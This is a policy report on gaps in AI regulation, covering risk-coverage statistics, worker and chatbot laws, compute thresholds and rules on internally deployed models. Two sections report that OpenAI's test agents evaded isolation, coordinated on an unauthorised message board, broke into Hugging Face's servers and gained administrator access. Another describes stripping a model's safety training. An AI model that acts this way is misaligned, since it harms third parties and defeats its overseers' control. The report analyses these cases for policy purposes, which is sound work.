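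The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping, warns on its *AI Governance Map* that the model misapplied the category "governance failure", so the results don't show that this risk is among the most covered. Hung and colleagues still list it among their four most mentioned risks, with 267 documents. The initiative also found that the model tends to record coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. That bias would inflate the counts, so the least covered risks may have even less coverage than the table shows.

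The study gives all 684 documents the same weight, so bills count as much as laws. In the larger archive from which the documents come, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes most documents as "hard law", meaning binding obligations that courts or authorities can enforce. Only 43% of these hard-law documents are enacted, and 46% are defunct. Equal weighting also means that a section on a hydrology fellowship in an enacted flood-monitoring law counts as much as a major executive order, though the section only suggests machine learning as a possible research topic.

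The laws that Congress has passed explain some of the emphasis on national security. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. Members of Congress can attach AI provisions to a defence bill that is likely to pass anyway, but a rule on chatbots or layoffs fits less easily there.

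*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also scored policies on enforcement. Only 2% of its policy-risk pairs earned the top score, given for provisions backed by enforcement. Almost all of these pairs involved the EU's AI Act or its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

### What the wider mapping adds

The same MIT group has classified more than 1,000 documents from the United States and elsewhere. The five least covered risks are the welfare of AI systems, interactions between AI agents, devaluation of human effort, concentration of power, and environmental harm. These are also among the least covered in the federal study. The online version of CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) uses a copy of the document archive from 23 March.

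This agreement adds little confidence, because most documents in the wider archive are also from the American federal government, and the same model scored them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative hopes to add more documents from other countries. For now, its map can't show whether the EU or China neglects the same risks as the United States.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stage* reports that the documents most often address risks when a system is in use or about to be. They tend to cover risks to society, and risks specific to the most advanced models, at only a few stages of a model's life. The Initiative also found that many documents refer to "AI systems" in general, and fewer single out a particular kind, such as generative AI.

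A count like this cannot show what a particular law requires. The federal study also leaves out state and foreign law, which contain the new rules on some of the neglected risks.

### Harm to workers

AI can harm workers when employers use it to watch, discipline or dismiss them, or to replace them. Automated management software is already common. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

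No company policy in the AIR 2024 comparison named harm to workers, and the federal order that did name it is no longer in force. California Governor Gavin Newsom approved the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first such law in the country. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone.

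The law also applies when an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. Suppose a warehouse's software marks a worker as too slow and recommends dismissing her. A manager must first corroborate this, perhaps by reading her file or talking to her colleagues. If her scanner turns out to have been broken for a week, the company cannot use the recommendation. If the company does dismiss her, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on the software and that a person corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the software used. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law.

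Two companion laws take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with a safety exception whose scope is still unclear. SB 951 adds to the notices that California employers must already give before mass layoffs. If automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the notice must state how many people will lose their jobs, which tasks the employer is automating and what type of technology will do them.

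These laws leave considerable gaps. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools, according to Elletson (2025) in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and would have protected independent contractors as well as employees. The new one covers only discipline and dismissal of employees, so it does not help a delivery driver who works as a contractor. An employer can also argue that it relied on the software partly but not "primarily", which a worker will find hard to disprove if she never receives a notice.

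The laws do even less about AI replacing workers. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* points out that they mostly concern the use of AI to cut jobs or monitor staff, rather than to do the staff's work. SB 951 requires a company to explain a mass layoff but doesn't prevent the layoff. The requirement doesn't apply if the company stops hiring junior staff because a model now does their work, since no one is laid off.

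The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects. It classes software for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, and since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so a European applicant rejected by a program today can't yet invoke them.

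### Concentration of economic power

A few companies own the most capable models and the data centres that run them. If AI takes over a growing share of paid work, income that now goes to millions of employees could go to those companies instead, and the companies' political influence could grow too. Experts in the survey expected this shift to reinforce itself, since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people hold power partly because economies and states need their labour and consent. If that need weakens, strikes, boycotts and even elections may have less effect.

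When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included concentration of power. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, at 26.8%.

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act govern what developers do with their models and what they report, but none limits how much computing power or market share one company may hold. SB 53 comes closest to addressing the concentration of computing power with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to the large companies' data centres. For now, the law provides only for a consortium to plan it.

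Competition law fills part of the gap. Authorities can block a merger or punish a company that abuses a dominant position, whatever technology it sells. But they generally can't act against a company that grows because its product is better, so AI could concentrate wealth without anyone breaking a rule. Companies won't restrict themselves either. As *Most AI governance doesn't govern* puts it, "No company is going to write binding provisions about its own market concentration."

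AI law may not be the right place to address this risk. Taxes and competition policy are older tools for the same problem, and a legislature could use them without mentioning AI. The federal study would then record no improvement, even if the policy worked. It found that only one of 21 documents covers the risk in detail, which shows a gap in federal AI policy but not necessarily in the law as a whole.

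### Environmental harm

Training and running AI models takes electricity, and making the hardware takes minerals and energy. The environmental damage builds up across many data centres, each of which may serve several companies' models, so it is difficult to attribute to any one model.

The EU AI Act deals with energy use mainly by requiring providers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. This duty sets no limit on consumption, so a provider could double the energy it uses to train its next model and still comply by recording the new figure. The public has no right to see these figures.

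General environmental law covers some of what AI rules leave out. A power station that burns gas for a data centre needs the usual permits, but the regulator considers emissions from that site, not how fast demand for AI is growing. The two federal documents with detailed measures are too few to close the gap, and the count does not show whether either became law.

Politics may change faster than the documents have. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly, according to voter surveys, because of concerns about AI and data centres. Voters who worry about data centres may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than the climate, and a law that lowered bills wouldn't necessarily reduce emissions.

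### Interacting agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing to people, buying things or running programs. When many agents interact, they can cause harm that none would cause alone. For example, the pricing agents of two competing shops might learn to keep prices high even though neither owner told them to. An error in one agent's work can also spread to every other agent that relies on it.

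In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

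The EU AI Act offers a way to respond to a case like this, because one provider was responsible for all the agents. Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their systems caused, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

That route is much weaker when the agents belong to different companies. The developer of one shop's pricing agent can test the agent alone and perhaps against copies of itself, but not against every agent that other developers will release. Customers of two shops may pay too much even if both developers meet all their duties. Competition law was written for people who agree to fix prices, so a court would have to decide whether two programs can "agree".

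Hung and colleagues add that there is little settled law on who is liable for what an AI agent does, or what contracts an agent can enter into. They also worry about the pace of lawmaking. Some of the documents in their study took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

European officials are still deciding whether to take up AI agents. On 16 November 2026, the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice, discussed agents and AI companions as possible topics for its future work.

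### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people come to rely on a chatbot for comfort or company, which can leave them open to manipulation or crowd out their other relationships. This can happen even when the product works as intended, because its developer may have set out to make a chatbot that is always patient, available and agreeable.

The statistics don't separate this harm from the broader category of "overreliance and unsafe use." The 82 federal documents in that category include some about people trusting AI too much in a medical emergency, which has little to do with loneliness. Experts in the survey ranked overreliance only 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but 8th when they chose their main concerns. The severity scale runs up to a million deaths, so it is poorly suited to measuring a teenager's withdrawal from her friends. Saeri and colleagues suggest that it may miss some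 of what worries people.

American states have been quicker than the federal government here. On 13 October 2025, Newsom signed a California law that requires safeguards on companion chatbots, partly to stop children from forming unhealthy bonds with them, as Elletson reports. As signed, the law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. In April 2026, *AI Law Center* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Orrick, referred to "the wave of new state chatbot laws".

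China's national measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. In *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026), the South China Morning Post reported that two of the country's largest technology companies would switch off their humanlike custom agents. The law therefore appears to have changed what these companies offer before anyone enforced it. Users who had enjoyed the agents harmlessly lost them too. Requiring a reminder every three hours avoids that loss.

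Adults are the most obvious group left out of rules on chatbot dependence. A legislature can require a pop-up reminder for a fourteen-year-old without much controversy, but a lonely fifty-year-old who talks to a chatbot every evening may be better off for it, and can decide that for himself. Protecting children also depends on whether the company knows, or tries to find out, its users' ages. And an inspector can more easily check that a reminder appears than whether it makes anyone less dependent.

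In November, the EU's Advisory Forum discussed whether to start work on AI companions. That discussion has not yet led to any EU duty specific to them.

### Non-consensual intimate imagery

Someone can use an image model to turn an ordinary photograph of a colleague or classmate into a realistic fake nude. The picture humiliates the person it depicts, and copies can circulate for years.

Public and private rules once contained little specifically about non-consensual fake nudes. Of the nine companies whose policies AIR 2024 covers, only Stability AI named non-consensual nudity. The federal study has no separate category for it. The study's definition of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes sexual imagery, although an appendix prints that definition beside the wrong risk. Its count of 160 documents on fraud therefore doesn't show how many deal with fake nudes.

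In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Several states have added their own penalties for deepfakes. These laws apply mainly after an image is already in circulation, and an image can spread through a school in less than 48 hours.

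As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring people to disclose that they were artificial. Disclosure does little for a girl shown in a sexual deepfake, whose classmates may already know that it is fake. The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

Legislators closed this gap little more than two years after the AI Act was adopted, but concentration of power and environmental harm remain almost untouched. Hung and colleagues observe that coverage tends to be thin where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where responsibility is unclear. A fake nude has an identifiable victim, a maker and a tool that produced it, and hardly anyone will defend the practice in public. Legislators can ban it without deciding how much electricity an industry should use or how large a company may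 become.

Enforcement will be harder. The authorities can easily find a website that advertises "undressing" software, or a well-known chatbot that complies with requests to undress people in photos. But a boy who has downloaded an open-weight image model can use it on his own computer without any company seeing the request, and the authorities will probably learn of it only if he shares the result.

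## How laws decide which models and developers are covered

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly defined which AI models their laws cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's strictest duties apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. In China, coverage depends instead on whether a company offers its service to the public.

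### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that computers perform while training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

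Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23 (EU, general-purpose)? | Above 10^25 (EU, systemic risk)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
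|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two smallest models are real models that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe without naming. The one with fewer parameters used more training compute because its training data contained eleven times as much text.

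The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Applying the formula to the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Mistakenly using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

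Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes its estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

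Providers must count the compute used for fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and for generating any private synthetic data (training material that an AI model produced) toward the 10^25 compute threshold. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for generating all 100. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

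### The EU's two thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act requires "significant generality" but gives no number. The Commission's non-binding guidelines suggest that a model qualifies if it exceeds 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the figure at 10^22, according to Freshfields. The Commission raised it because some of the small models it had used for comparison were academic or non-profit research projects. When the final guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

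The Commission's compute figure is only a guide. A model that does nothing except transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, but a smaller model counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be versatile. The Act's preamble gives a different rule of thumb: at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the table exceeds that parameter count but falls short of the compute figure.

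The upper threshold concerns systemic risk. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so they often have to notify the Commission before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of meeting the duties.

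The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Uuk. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

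The Commission could designate an efficient model below 10^25 operations, but it would first have to find out about the model. Under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify. If a company's model matched the most advanced models using 5 × 10^24 operations, the company would have the duties that come with systemic risk but would not have to tell the Commission that the model exists.

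### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains or starts training one is a "frontier developer" and has some basic reporting duties. Most of the law's requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

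The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models derived from them using more than $5 million of compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version instead adopts California's definition of covered models, and that it also exempts academic research.

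Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the law also uses the 10^26 figure, and its revenue threshold is again $500 million. None of the three laws is limited to local companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that they cover effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because users in those states can access its models.

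The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A new laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing in its first year. It would count as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework.

The authorities may also not know whom the law covers, since developers often keep their training compute secret. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that New York's law has a registration system but SB 53 doesn't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, also requires registration. From 2027, it forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A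 developer that wrongly believes its model was trained with less than 10^26 operations won't register in New York or Illinois.

California's legislators expected their definitions to need updating. The law acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

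### China's public-service test

China's Interim Measures apply to companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes businesses, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures set no minimum for compute, revenue or users, so they cover a ten-person company with a public chatbot but not a bank that runs a far more capable model for its own analysts.

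This makes sense for a law that is largely about what the public reads and sees. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people also have to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the test is poorly suited to dangers that don't depend on a large audience, since a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous even with a single user. The test is also awkward to apply when a developer only publishes a model's parameters, because other companies then run the services.

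### Where compute thresholds fail

Better algorithms allow developers to reach the same level of ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. With the study's margin of error, 5 to 14 months per halving, the time would be between about a year and a half and almost four years. The study measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous those models are.

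As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold can miss highly capable models. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A few months later, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with less than a tenth of that and reported that it outperformed Meta's model on most tests. The EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to Meta's model but not to DeepSeek-V3.

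A company's newer model can also take less compute to train than its older one. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published either figure, so outsiders can't check whether either model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

Distillation is even cheaper. A developer has a large "teacher" model write answers and trains a small "student" model on them. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes students trained on about 800,000 examples. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. That student started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that it was better at anything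 else.

Under the EU's guidelines, providers do not count the compute used to train the teacher model. They must count the compute used to generate its answers, unless the answers are publicly available, but this adds very little. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates ten billion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's upper threshold. New York's abandoned clause on derived models was aimed at this problem, although students as cheap as DeepSeek's would probably have fallen below the clause's $5 million minimum.

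None of these laws counts the compute that a model uses to answer questions after training, although it can greatly affect how well the model performs. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the same competition's problems with one attempt at each. The model solved 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when it made 1,000 attempts and a scoring program chose among them. A customer who can pay for more compute can therefore get better results from a model than its training compute would suggest, since that figure was the same in all three cases.

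A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be ordinary products by then, but their developers will still have to file reports on catastrophic risk.

### Open-weight models

The EU lifts three duties for providers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, since publishing a model's parameters reveals little about either. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic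 risk.

Many models that people call "open" don't qualify. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish the parameters and explain the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence fails this test. So does one that requires large companies to ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A provider may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

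SB 53's definitions make no exception for open-weight models. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same reporting duties as one that sells access. The law doesn't apply to smaller open models.

### Companies that change another company's model

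Thousands of companies fine-tune models they didn't develop. Under the EU's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, a third would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or training on another five trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently come close to this threshold.

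If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, a company modifying a 400-billion-parameter model reaches the limit with roughly a quarter of the compute it would need if it knew the original figure.

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only their own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its provider takes on all the duties that come with that status.

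California and New York are more lenient towards companies that modify existing models. Under California's SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's definition also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

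These tests all miss one of the most dangerous changes to a model, the removal of its safeguards, because it takes so little compute. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov stripped the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 30 minutes on a single chip. Even a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second could complete only 1.8 × 10^18 in that time. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so a third of the original training compute is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, more than a million times as much.

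The person who publishes such a stripped model is therefore unlikely to count as its provider in the EU. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but its FAQ describes the test as the way to decide. If the original model has systemic risk, its own provider remains responsible for assessing and reducing that risk. According to Mondaq, the possibility of removing safeguards is among the factors that can influence systemic risk under the Act, so the provider should consider it before publishing the parameters, because it can't recall copies afterwards. If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, nobody has a duty under the AI Act to assess systemic risk from the stripped version.

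A company can also be responsible for a model it had no part in training. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market in its terms, but a European start-up builds the model into its product anyway, the start-up counts as the model's provider and has to document how the model was trained.

### Alternatives to counting compute

The main argument for compute thresholds is that a company can estimate its compute before training begins, while it can still plan its tests and a regulator can prepare. The thresholds also spare small developers, as the $100 million in New York's original test suggests. A university group that fine-tunes a small model can tell without a lawyer that SB 53 doesn't cover it. SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds are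 simple and can be applied early, but outsiders can't easily verify them.

Capability tests address the danger more directly than thresholds based on training compute. If evaluators find that a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack, it hardly matters how many operations were used to train it. But evaluators can only test a model once it exists, and the results depend on how much time and which tools they have. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason not to test thoroughly.

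The EU's standard for capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, and the Commission expects the standard to rise over time. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could therefore stop meeting the standard once better models appear, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

A threshold based on the number of users makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses one, placing extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User thresholds are much less useful for risks from weapons or cyberattacks, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people run on their own computers.

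A government can also let an official decide which models are covered. Crowell & Moring report that a recent executive order from President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, instead of defining them by compute, left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can respond to a new technique faster than a legislature can, but companies can't tell in advance whether their next model will be covered.

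Laws could also regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed basing duties on characteristics of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. This would deal with several of the failures above. OpenAI, for example, would still be covered if it trained a smaller but better model, distilled a model or let one use more compute to answer. The $500 million revenue test partly does this, but it only applies to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A spending test on its own would include a new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales.

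A company test would miss a small company that cheaply copies the abilities of a large company's models, and distillation makes such copying more likely. A legislature that adopted this test would therefore still need a way to add individual models, as the European Commission can by designating them.

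## Models used inside the company before or without release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. California's SB 53, in force since January, mentions developers' internal use of their models, but it is unclear whether the law covered this one. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such models.

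### Why duties start at the market

Under product safety law, a manufacturer's duties usually begin when a product goes on sale. Before then, few people outside the company come into contact with it, and its design may change every week. Once it is on sale, inspectors can examine a finished version. Customers also complain, journalists test the product and competitors point out its faults.

Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI laws inherited the assumptions behind this approach, including that a company develops a product before using it and that the danger comes from use outside the company. Toy makers do work this way, but an AI developer can use a model to work on its own code while still training it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models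 are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

The same model can also do more damage inside the company. Customers use a version that refuses many harmful requests, through an interface with limited permissions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may allow it to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A mistake by an internal agent may then introduce a fault into the next model, rather than just giving a customer a bad answer.

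There is still a case for regulating a model only once it is released, though this case rests on the assumption that any harm before then stays inside the company. The company's researchers know more about the model than the public does, they can switch it off, and they need to experiment with versions that nobody should sell.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI intended many of the agents running on these models to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June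 and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the agents' messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The managers overseeing the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck on these tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

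Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI calls the primary driver. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and was testing it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

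Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and another research firm, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't confirm what OpenAI knew in May and June.

### Three gaps in four sets of rules

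Kwon and Casper look for gaps in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill in September 2025. It would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems.

New York amended the RAISE Act after adopting it. The text on the New York State Senate website repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Kwon and Casper list an older bill in their references, but the section numbers they cite match the new article, so their findings apply to the final version.

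| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What do the authorities learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | When the model changes materially, in the provider's judgement | The provider's general framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, but one key duty depends on "extensive" use, which the law doesn't define | When the developer's own criteria require it, with regular summaries | Confidential summaries, without the underlying data |
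| RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of large developers |
| Federal bill | Partly; its ban on deployment applies only to release outside the company | Before release | Code, training data and model parameters, on request |

**Unclear scope.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use most directly. Both require a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that has few users but does a great deal of work, such as one that five researchers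 use to run a thousand agents day and night. New York may be able to define the term without a new law, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit hardly matters for public models, but the law may not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only internally in California.

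The federal bill defines deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody. A developer would have to hand over information about an internal model on request. If it refused, the bill's ban on deployment would not affect a model it never planned to release.

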